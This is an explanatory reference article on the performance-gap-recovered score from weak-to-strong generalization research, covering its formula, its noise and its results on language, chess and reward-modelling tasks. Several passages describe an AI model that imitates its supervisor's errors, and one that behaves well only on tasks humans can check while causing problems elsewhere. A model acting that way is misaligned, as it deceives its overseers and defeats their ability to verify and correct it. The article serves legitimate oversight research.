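# Performance gap recovered: how much of a strong model's ability weak supervision elicits, and what that says about scalable oversight

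## Supervising a model more capable than its supervisor

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score from experiments in which a weaker AI model supervises the training of a stronger one. It is the fraction of the gap in ability between the two that the stronger model closes despite poor supervision. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the score in December 2023. Developers train AI systems largely on human judgments of their output, and the researchers expected those judgments to become unreliable once systems do things that people cannot evaluate. They wanted to study that problem with existing models.

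### Training that runs on human judgment

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, while an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make its predictions less wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information about language, facts and code but mostly continues text in the manner of its training data. The base version of GPT-4, for example, does not readily follow instructions.

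Developers therefore fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The examples may be questions with correct answers, or conversations that show how an assistant should reply. For assistants such as ChatGPT, the most important kind of fine-tuning has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced PGR, describes the steps. People read several responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then use the reward model to score the assistant's responses, and train the assistant by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

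In the usual formulation the reward model assigns each response a number *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the predicted chance that the person picks A is about 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Nothing in the procedure checks whether A is actually the better response. If raters tend to pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher numbers, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards confidence. Burns and colleagues think RLHF works very well when people can tell good behaviour from bad.

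People can supervise models somewhat more capable than themselves, because judging work is often easier than producing it. In a post called *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, roughly estimates the size of this advantage from OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The level of output that hired raters could evaluate corresponded to about 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining compute than the level at which they could write good answers themselves. This margin is wide but finite, and the estimate comes from one pool of generalist workers on one set of tasks.

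### A program of a million lines

Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. A reward model trained on human ratings of simpler programs would still score this code, but nobody knows in advance how accurate the score would be.

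In 2023 this was hypothetical. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a change of more than a million lines, which AI had written in 11 days, into Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and he used an unreleased one for the job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) he explains why he trusted the result. He watched the process and read output for signs of trouble, but most of the assurance came from a test suite with over a million checks and from other copies of Claude, which he had prompted to look for faults in every line. This case is easier than the one Burns and colleagues imagined, because the new code translated an existing program into another programming language. The old program's behaviour supplied a standard of correctness, and the tests already existed. They show whether the new program acts like the old one in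 the situations they cover. A novel program of the same size would have no such standard, and a reviewer looking for a deliberately hidden danger could not rely on the tests at all.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though one researcher's remark is weak evidence about a whole company. Raters who lack the time to check work harm training much as raters who can't understand it do, because both often produce wrong labels.

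### Two ways to keep supervision reliable

Scalable oversight is supervision of AI that stays reliable as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) specify that the supervision may consist of labels, reward signals or critiques, and that it must remain effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Researchers have pursued two approaches, which Ansh Radhakrishnan distinguishes in a LessWrong post. Developers can strengthen the supervisor until it is again more capable than the system it supervises, or they can accept weak supervision and try to get the system to generalize correctly from it.

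Debate belongs to the first line of work. A model proposes an answer and then argues both for and against it, and a human judge decides which side has the stronger arguments. The judge doesn't have to solve the original problem, only to assess which side's case holds up against the other's objections. In a related family of methods, people supervise a model with the help of an AI assistant that writes critiques pointing out flaws in its work. They supervise the assistant in the same way, so each improved model can help supervise the next.

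Bowman and colleagues tested about the simplest version of such help. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, with five people per task and 100 questions each. The published figures also leave out one person from each group who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions). Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design requires people who know less than the model, so the gain applies to people in that position and may shrink for anyone better informed. *Confirmation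 bias* (2025), a paper on human raters with AI help, notes that other studies of human–AI teams found the benefit to depend heavily on the task.

Debate has less evidence behind it. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes that evidence as primarily theoretical, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that debate and similar techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

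The second line leaves the labels flawed. Leike's example is truthfulness. People answer the questions they can, with some mistakes, and developers train a large model on those answers, hoping it learns the general idea of giving true answers and applies it to questions that no person can answer. If this works, the model ends up more accurate than the people who trained it, but nobody can check its answers to the questions that matter most. Leike calls this a "leap of faith on generalization" and is not a fan of taking it. He would rather use the technique as a cross-check on models trained some other way, or combine the two lines by having people label examples with AI assistance and then having a strong model generalize from these better labels. He thinks that either line, if it worked perfectly, could solve the problem alone.

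Burns and colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for the first line of work and contrast their own work with it, while *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists weak-to-strong generalization among the scalable oversight protocols. The wider sense, in which the phrase names the goal, is more convenient for comparing the two lines, since both have to show that supervision still works when the supervisor is less capable than the model.

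### A small model in place of the human

Generalization from human labels to superhuman behaviour is hard to study directly because broadly superhuman systems do not exist, and if one did, the experimenters could not grade it. Burns and colleagues therefore use a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. Like the future human supervisor, the small model supplies training labels to a system more capable than itself. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models, and Burns and colleagues use the same term for the small model.

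Researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on a task with correct answers, which makes it a competent but limited supervisor. The supervisor then labels new examples, and the researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They test the student against correct answers they have held back. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student does better than its supervisor. The researchers also fine-tune the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. PGR expresses the student's result as a position between the supervisor's performance and this ceiling.

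With this substitution, the experimenters have the correct answers and can see exactly where the student went right or wrong. They can use any pair of models and any task with known answers, and experiments are quick because they need no human raters. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spans a factor of ten million.

This wide gap also explains why this research and the work on debate and critiques have mostly used different models. The generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between supervisor and student is large. But as Radhakrishnan points out, a supervisor that takes part in a debate must at least be able to follow instructions, and a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, falls far short of that. Burns and colleagues also list a separate limitation of their set-up, which is that a small model may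 not make the same sort of mistakes as a human rater.

### Eliciting and teaching

It may seem odd that a student could surpass its only source of labels, since a teacher usually has something the student lacks. Developers often train models this way through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more powerful one and gains part of its ability. If the weak-to-strong experiments worked like that, the large model could not surpass the small model that supervises it.

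Weak supervision might still work because the large model has already been through far more pretraining than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues assume that it has formed good internal representations of the tasks in question. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also has the internal knowledge needed to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only need to indicate which of the many things the model can do is wanted, which Burns and colleagues call eliciting what the strong model already knows. A few thousand mediocre labels might be enough to identify a task, even though they would be a poor way to teach it.

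Bowman and colleagues give a usable definition of what it means for a model to "know" how to do a task. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. It is misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when someone simply asks it to do the task. Fine-tuning the large model on correct labels tests whether it is capable, and fine-tuning it on the small model's labels tests whether weak supervision can bring that capability out.

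Weak supervision can fail in two ways. The large model may have no good representation of the task, in which case there is nothing for the weak labels to elicit. Or it may have one but learn to predict what the supervisor would say instead of doing the task, since the labels are compatible with both. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own version of the experiments, notes that the model would ideally learn the intended task and ignore the supervisor's mistakes, but could reduce its training error further by modelling them. With a human supervisor, a model that did this would tell people what they would have concluded anyway, including where they are wrong.

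### What an indicator has to do

Alignment researchers disagree widely about how hard it is to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Some expect improved versions of current methods to work on systems somewhat beyond human ability. Leike considered it plausible that refined versions of current techniques could handle models with 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one, though he called the figure a rough guess. Others expect the methods to fail at about the point where people can no longer check what the systems do. Experience with current systems does not settle the disagreement, because people could check most of what those systems did. By the time direct evidence arrives, the systems that provide it may already be in use, which is why researchers are interested in something they can measure now.

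Measuring performance gap recovered is not enough to settle how well RLHF will scale to superhuman models. Burns and colleagues wrote in their 2023 summary of findings that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to such models. The peer-reviewed version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), replaces "will likely" with "may" in the corresponding sentence, although the main results had not changed.

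An observation helps settle a disagreement only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result has a 60% chance if oversight will keep working and a 20% chance if it will break. Seeing the result triples the odds that oversight will keep working, so someone who began at 50% should move to 75%. If both sides had given the result a 90% chance, seeing it would not change anyone's estimate.

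This rules out some natural candidates. One is good behaviour on tasks that people can check, if the worry is a model that deliberately works against its developers. Radhakrishnan notes that such a model could probably tell checkable tasks from the rest and behave well on them while causing problems elsewhere. It would then score the same as a trustworthy model on the checkable tasks.

An indicator also has to stay tied to the risk people are worried about, which is harder when the indicator is precise. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers about danger signs in automated AI research, in which one participant said that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the risk it stands for. PGR is about as concrete as an indicator can be, so the doubt is whether it meets the other half of the requirement, that people who expect oversight to hold and people who expect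 it to break would predict different values.

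## How the score is computed

Computing PGR for one task takes two pretrained models of different sizes, three fine-tuning runs and a dataset with known answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the steps and formula that Burns and colleagues set out, and other papers mostly vary the details.

### Three training runs and a test

The experimenters set aside a test set and split the remaining examples in half. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept examples built on the same question in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could learn the answer to a question in one half and then label a near-copy of it in the other, and its labels would look better than its ability warrants.

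They fine-tune the weak supervisor on the first half, using the correct answers. Its score on the test set is the weak performance. The supervisor then labels the second half, which it has never seen. Labels for the first half would be of little use, because the supervisor would reproduce many of the correct answers it was trained on.

Next, the experimenters fine-tune the strong student on the second half with the supervisor's labels. The student never trains on the correct labels, though it may have picked up some answers in pretraining. The experimenters then fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels to get the strong ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) uses the second half for this run too, so that the student and the ceiling model see the same questions and differ only in the labels. Finally, the experimenters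 evaluate all three models on the same test set and score them against the correct answers.

The form of the label depends on the task. Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into yes/no problems. A multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs for the model to mark right or wrong, with the two classes balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The labels for these problems are the supervisor's probabilities ("soft labels"), so the student can learn the difference between an answer rated 55% likely to be correct and one rated 99%. In chess, the label is the single move to which the supervisor gives the highest probability. The supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, with 5,000 for the test. In reward modelling, the label is the supervisor's probability that a person would prefer the second of two responses.

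Later experiments use more splits. EleutherAI keeps a fourth set of examples, labelled by the supervisor, for deciding when to stop training the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues have AI agents try to raise the score. The researchers test on two sets, one similar to the training data and one that is harder or from other sources. They keep the correct labels on a separate server, and the agents submit predictions and receive a PGR.

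### The formula, worked on images

With the three test scores in hand, the calculation is short:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The numerator is what the student gained over its supervisor. The denominator, the gap, is what it would have gained by reaching the ceiling.

The simplest numbers come from an image recognition experiment in an appendix to the paper by Burns and colleagues. The task was to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which the experimenters didn't need to train because it could already do the task. The students were two models from the DINO family, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images, and the experimenters kept another 10,000 for the test. They kept the students' weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier (a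 "linear probe") on top of each. Performance is the share of test images for which the model's first choice is the right category.

| Student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | Gain | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

For the first student, the formula gives 4.1 / 7.1, or 57.7% from the rounded accuracies (the published 57.8% presumably comes from unrounded ones). For the second student, it gives 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%.

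The second student gained nearly twice as much accuracy over AlexNet as the first but has a lower PGR, because its ceiling is more than 11 points higher. It fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, while the first fell 3.0 points short. To match the first student's PGR, it would have needed an accuracy of about 67.2%. The second student is still the better choice for anyone who only wants the best classifier that AlexNet's labels can produce, since PGR measures the share of the model's ability that the labels brought out.

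PGR can fall even when supervision is producing better models. If researchers train larger and larger students with the same supervisor, for example, accuracy can rise at every step while the ceiling rises fast enough to lower PGR. Readers need the accuracies as well as the score to tell this case from one in which the students are getting worse.

A PGR of 0 is also ambiguous because it covers outcomes that are very different for oversight. EleutherAI points out that a student would score 0 if it imitated its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, or if it made just as many mistakes on entirely different examples.

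The formula also leaves out how good the large model was before fine-tuning. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student can therefore beat its supervisor, and so have a positive PGR, but still be worse than the original model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds a second measure for a similar reason. It compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels used to train the supervisor. If that model does better, there was no practical reason to use the supervisor, whatever the PGR.

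### Scores below zero

When the student does worse than its supervisor, the numerator and the score are both negative. There is no lower limit, and a negative score is a poor measure of how far the student fell below its supervisor. Guo and Yang ran the protocol on small open models and published two results that show this. On a dataset of everyday moral judgments, the supervisor scored 79.0%, the student 60.5% and the ceiling model 86.5%, for a PGR of −2.44. On school maths problems, the three figures were 11.6%, 9.2% and 12.6%, for a PGR of −2.43. The student fell 18.5 points below its supervisor on moral judgments and 2.4 points below on maths. The PGRs are almost identical because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was 7.5 points on moral judgments and only 1 point on maths.

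PGR becomes misleading when the supervisor outscores the ceiling, because the gap is then negative and worse students get higher scores. In Guo and Yang's test of commonsense inference, Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B. The supervisor scored 89.4%, while the ceiling, Llama3-8B fine-tuned on correct labels, scored 89.1%, a gap of −0.3 points. The plainly fine-tuned student, at 86.6%, would have a PGR of about +9.3, while a better student that reached 90.0% would have a PGR of −2. Both PGR values are this report's own calculations. Guo and Yang leave these cells of their table empty and call the metric invalid there.

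These two models are of similar size and were probably never a good stand-in for weak and strong, but a negative gap can also arise between models of very different capacity. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which the right answer depends on a single direction in a space with very many dimensions. A strong model that starts from random weights is almost perpendicular to that direction. If the concept has no simple linear or quadratic trend to follow, and the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, training fails to turn the model towards the answer, even with correct labels. The weak supervisor is better than random by assumption, so the strong model's "ceiling" falls below the supervisor's score. Although this result is about an idealised model, it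 shows that the formula presupposes a large model that can learn the task from the available examples. In this analysis, pretraining supplies that ability.

Researchers mostly avoid small gaps. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect on them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, explains that they chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial. This is sensible, since PGR is close to meaningless when the gap is small, but it means that published scores come disproportionately from tasks on which the larger model has a clear advantage.

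### How precise the score is

A different test set or random seed would slightly change each of the three measured performances. Because PGR divides one small difference by another, small errors in the accuracies can become large errors in the score.

A rough formula follows if the three errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. Write p for the PGR and G for the gap. If the student's measured performance rises by a small amount, p rises by that amount divided by G. If the ceiling rises, p changes by −p/G times the amount. If the supervisor's performance rises, p changes by −(1 − p)/G times the amount, since the student's gain and the gap both shrink. Squaring the three effects, adding them and taking the square root gives

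standard error of PGR ≈ (σ / G) × √(1 + p² + (1 − p)²)

This derivation and the numbers that follow from it are this reference's own arithmetic, not results from the papers. For scores between 0 and 1, the square root lies between about 1.2 and 1.4, so the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the error to the gap.

If σ is one percentage point, about the sampling error of a 60% accuracy measured on 2,400 examples, the standard error of the score is about 0.17 for the first ImageNet student and 0.07 for the second. Their scores differ by 0.16, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 after allowing for their shared supervisor, so errors of this size would be too large to tell which student recovered more of its gap. The actual test had 10,000 images, which reduces the sampling error to about half a point and makes the difference just under two standard errors. The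 evidence that the second student is more accurate is much stronger.

Treating the three models' errors as independent is a simplification. All three models take the same test, so an unusually hard batch of questions lowers all their scores, and subtracting the scores cancels this shared part of the error. The formula therefore overstates the error. But results can also differ between fine-tuning runs on the same data and between ways of splitting the data, and the formula misses this variation because it accounts only for test-set sampling.

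The formula also stops working when σ is about as large as the gap. For the school maths result above, which has a gap of one point, a σ of one point would give a standard error of about 4.3. That number can't be taken literally, because the gap could easily have come out at zero or below.

Published error bars on PGR do not always include variation in the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for a single weak supervisor. The paper's figures imply a gap of about 21 points between supervisor and ceiling, and dividing 0.009 by that gap gives almost exactly the reported PGR error of 0.042. This suggests that the error bar reflects variation in the student alone. If all three accuracies varied equally, the standard error would be about 0.052, a modest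 difference because the gap is wide.

Noise may be one reason some researchers have stopped relying on the score. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR in an appendix but uses plain test accuracy in its main text, on the grounds that variations in PGR between weak supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights".

### Choices that move the number

Two teams can follow the protocol and still get different scores from the same pair of models, because the protocol leaves several choices open.

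**The measure of performance.** Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy. Using the error rate instead would leave PGR unchanged, because the numerator and denominator would both change sign. *Discrepancies are Virtue* writes PGR in terms of excess error, meaning error beyond the lowest achievable, and the subtracted constant cancels too. Switching to ROC AUC, as EleutherAI does, can change PGR. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". If a student ranks every true statement above every false one but gives all of them a probability over 50%, its accuracy on a balanced test is 50% but its AUC is 1. If a student learns its supervisor's bias toward answering "yes", a PGR computed from accuracy falls, while one computed from AUC may not. EleutherAI's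 scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, even on the same datasets.

**Combining tasks.** Burns and colleagues report the median PGR over their 22 language tasks. In Guo and Yang's results for Llama2-7B supervising Llama2-13B, the method of combining tasks changes the sign of the score. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.21, 0.39, −2.25 and 0.24 on the four datasets, which gives a median of 0.22 and a mean of −0.35. Averaging the accuracies first and computing a single PGR from the averages gives −0.28. The median is the natural choice when a single task with a small gap can produce a large negative PGR. But it hides that the student did almost 12 points worse than its supervisor on one of the four tasks, which a safety researcher would want to know.

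When there are several supervisors, *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* computes a PGR against each and averages the results, so adding a supervisor can change the score even if the student stays the same.

Anthropic describes a score of 1, the ceiling, as the best performance the strong model could deliver. In practice, experimenters measure the ceiling with one training run on a limited number of correct labels, and more examples or better settings might have raised it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a reason to think the strong model could often do better than this measured ceiling. The paper averages 180 training runs, covering 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Before training, the strong models had an accuracy of 75.1%. The supervisors were 4.1 points above that, the students 7.4 points and the ceiling models 11.2 points. But on some questions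 the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, and a student that combined everything the two models knew would have been 14.1 points above the starting level.

From these averages, the PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46, with the usual ceiling and 3.3 / 10.0, or 0.33, with the higher one. These ratios are this reference's own arithmetic, and a PGR computed run by run might differ. The higher ceiling is perhaps too demanding, since no known method picks out the right model on every question. Still, the students learned some of what only their supervisors knew, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. A student can therefore pass the usual ceiling and score above 1, and in Guo and Yang's experiments a few did beat the model trained on correct labels.

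*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) applies the same formula to different models to define a "reasoning gap recovered". The supervisor is a small model that has learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the student learns from its worked solutions, and the ceiling is the large model after reinforcement learning. This score measures how much of the benefit of a resource-intensive training method a less demanding one can deliver, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the same as a PGR of 0.6. Burns and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem when they tested an extra training step that also improved models trained on correct labels. They gave the ceiling model the same step so that the student's score would not rise just from more training.

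A lower ceiling raises the PGR even if the student does not change. If the ceiling in the first ImageNet experiment had been two points lower, at 61.7%, the PGR would have been 80% instead of 58%. Researchers who propose a new method for training students have much more reason to tune the student carefully than the ceiling, so it is worth checking how much effort went into the ceiling before comparing scores from different papers.

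The student trains only on weak labels, but experimenters can still let the correct answers influence the score. One way is early stopping, which means ending training when performance on a held-out set is best. Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, stopping by the correct labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping by the weak labels. They call the former "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method. The correct answers can also affect the choice of method, which is harder to notice. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against the correct answers many times while developing their techniques. To limit the effect, they tuned settings on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets, and did not use GPT-4 for tuning.

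Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they like, and note that this essentially turns the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose among methods. Each PGR gives the agents some information about the correct answers, even though they never see a label. A PGR from a test set that researchers consulted once is far better evidence that the method will work on new data than the same PGR from a test set they consulted hundreds of times.

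### Where the correct answers come from

All three numbers in the formula depend on ground truth. The experimenters need it to score every model on the test and to train the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues allow ground truth in present experiments "for scientific and evaluation purposes", knowing that it will be missing for tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

What counts as ground truth also varies by task. A chess puzzle has a best move and a maths problem has an answer, but in reward modelling the "correct" labels are human raters' choices between two responses. A student with a PGR of 1 on that task predicts the raters' choices as well as the same model does after training on the raters' labels. Sharing the raters' biases would raise a student's score, and PGR doesn't measure whether the raters were right.

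EleutherAI concludes from its results, which varied greatly between datasets, that even if a model generalizes as its developers hoped, someone has to verify this using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Researchers who had only human labels for a superhuman model could still train the student, but they could not calculate any of the three numbers in the formula. PGR can be computed only for tasks on which someone can already check the answers.

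## Results on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues measured PGR on three kinds of task whose answers they could check: questions about text, chess puzzles, and predictions of which chatbot reply a person will prefer. Their supervisors and students were base models with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The supervisors' pretraining compute ranged from about a ten-millionth to about a tenth of GPT-4's, and the largest student was GPT-4 itself. With plain fine-tuning, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. The share of the gap they closed and the effect of making the student larger both varied a great deal between tasks. The effect of student size matters more for oversight, because human supervisors will stay roughly as capable as they are now while the models they supervise improve.

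### Language tasks

The 22 language datasets test skills such as reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, moral judgment and recognising whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues trained each student for up to two passes over the weakly labelled examples, stopping earlier if its accuracy on held-out weak labels had peaked.

The median PGR over the 22 datasets stays above 20% even when the supervisor is very weak and the student has many orders of magnitude more compute. It rises with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and is often above 50% for the largest students.

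The ceiling also generally rises with student size, so at the median, larger students had more ability and weak labels brought out a larger share of it. On some datasets, though, larger models did worse even when they trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues give two figures for GPT-4 as the student, each for a different supervisor. In their introduction, they report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a "GPT-2-level" model supervises it. Later they give a median PGR of about 25% with the smallest supervisor in the experiment. GPT-2 itself was not among the models, so "GPT-2-level" presumably means a member of the GPT-4 family with similar ability, but they do not say how much compute it had. An appendix gives an average of around 20% for plain fine-tuning. For the widest gap in the study, 20–25% is therefore the better estimate.

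On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning, by putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. This worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it rivalled fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. When the five examples had weak labels, the largest students did about as well as they did after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. Very little supervision was enough to bring out what these datasets test in a model of GPT-4's size, but it is less clear that this would be true for tasks that were not in its pretraining data.

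### Chess puzzles

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. The model is given the moves that led to each position and has to write the best next move. Many puzzles take several moves to solve, but only the first counts. A position usually allows dozens of legal moves, so a random guess is rarely right, unlike on the yes/no questions. The weak label is a single move. Students trained for five passes over the training data with no early stopping.

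On chess, PGR is close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and the students' accuracy hardly changes as they get larger. Larger supervisors raise PGR substantially, and it can exceed 40% when supervisor and student are close in compute. But for any given supervisor, PGR falls as the student grows, the opposite of the trend on the language tasks. When the gap between the two is wide, weak supervision elicits almost none of the student's extra chess ability. The accuracy curves flatten, and Burns and colleagues think they may even show inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse.

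Burns and colleagues also compared the students with the same models before fine-tuning. This was a demanding comparison because the pretraining data contained many chess games, all between players rated at least 1800 Elo, the strength of a good club player. Larger models were more accurate before fine-tuning, and some students with much weaker supervisors became less accurate after it.

For these students, a positive PGR is misleading. In an invented example, the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the large model solves 50% before fine-tuning, 45% after training on weak labels and 80% after training on correct ones. The PGR is 25/60, or 42%, but without any fine-tuning it would have been 30/60, or 50%. Training on the weak labels made the model worse at chess, and the PGR is positive only because the model started far ahead of its supervisor.

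The useful comparison is with the PGR the large model would get before any fine-tuning:

baseline PGR = (untrained student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Weak supervision has elicited something only if the student's PGR is higher than this baseline.

Another chess experiment suggests that the damage does not depend on wrong labels. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct answers to easy puzzles, with Elo ratings below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. Compared with their untrained versions, the models did better on the test set as a whole but about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Fine-tuning on a narrow range of play may shift the model towards that range. Ratings are an imperfect guide, since they describe how hard a whole puzzle is for humans and the models had to find only its first move.

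### Reward modelling

The third task uses the human comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models. The student trains for one pass on the supervisor's predicted probabilities, without early stopping.

On reward modelling, plain fine-tuning usually recovers about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student are fairly close in compute. Making the student larger does little to help. The gaps are also narrow: Burns and colleagues plot all the accuracies on a scale from 60% to 72%, so a PGR of 10% corresponds to a gain of about one percentage point or less. Such a small gain is hard to measure precisely, but PGR is low across many pairs of models, so the result is unlikely to be noise.

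Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers train assistants, but it covers only the first half of RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how often the reward model agreed with the raters and did not train an assistant against it. Reinforcement learning might exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes, which could make the assistant worse than the accuracy figures suggest.

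### Explanations for the contrast

Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-modelling results as an open question. Researchers have tested some possible answers, mostly on one task at a time.

One proposal is that base models do not naturally represent the comparison of two replies, so the weak labels have little to bring out. Burns and colleagues tested this in the reward-modelling experiment by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without the ratings. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also used the correct labels to choose the best moment to stop training, which is not a legitimate method, PGR reached 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. This is the most direct evidence on why reward modelling differs from those tasks, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the replies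 came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have seen better work than its supervisor could judge.

The language tasks may also have been easy because the models had met similar questions in pretraining. Simple science questions, for instance, very likely appear there in some form. High scores do not require this kind of exposure, as students in the ImageNet experiment had never seen a classification label and still reached PGRs of 42% and 58%. But that experiment doesn't show how much exposure contributed to the language results. Exposure also cannot be the only factor, since the models had seen a great many chess games and still showed a falling PGR, although those games recorded the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

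Imitation of the supervisor, the third candidate, can't explain why PGR rises with student size on only one of the three tasks. Closer copying by larger students would push PGR towards zero, but Burns and colleagues found that larger students agree less with their supervisors on language, chess and reward modelling alike. On chess, larger students departed further from the supervisor's moves, but with the smallest supervisors they still solved hardly any more puzzles.

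The training procedures also differed, and Burns and colleagues did not test how much this matters across tasks. Only the language students had early stopping. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop added roughly 5 points of PGR on the language tasks compared with training to the end, too little to explain the difference between 50% and 10%. The form of the chess labels may matter more, because a move alone does not show the student how sure the supervisor was.

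*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) offers a more general explanation based on the models' internal representations. In this analysis, a student repeats a supervisor's mistake when the supervisor's main representations cannot express the right answer and the student's main representations can express the mistake. The more these two conditions overlap, the further the student falls short of its ceiling.

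They illustrate this with a small mathematical example. The strong model's representation contains the correct answer exactly. The weak model's representation contains it mixed with random noise, and a number η between 0 and 1 gives the share that is signal. After training, the weak model has a mean squared error of 1 − η and the student has an error of (1 − η)². The ceiling model's error is close to zero. With η = 0.6, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16. Putting these errors into the PGR formula gives

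PGR = ((1 − η) − (1 − η)²) / (1 − η) = η

so the student recovers 60% of the gap. A better supervisor increases the share recovered as well as the starting point, which fits the finding that larger supervisors raised PGR on both language and chess.

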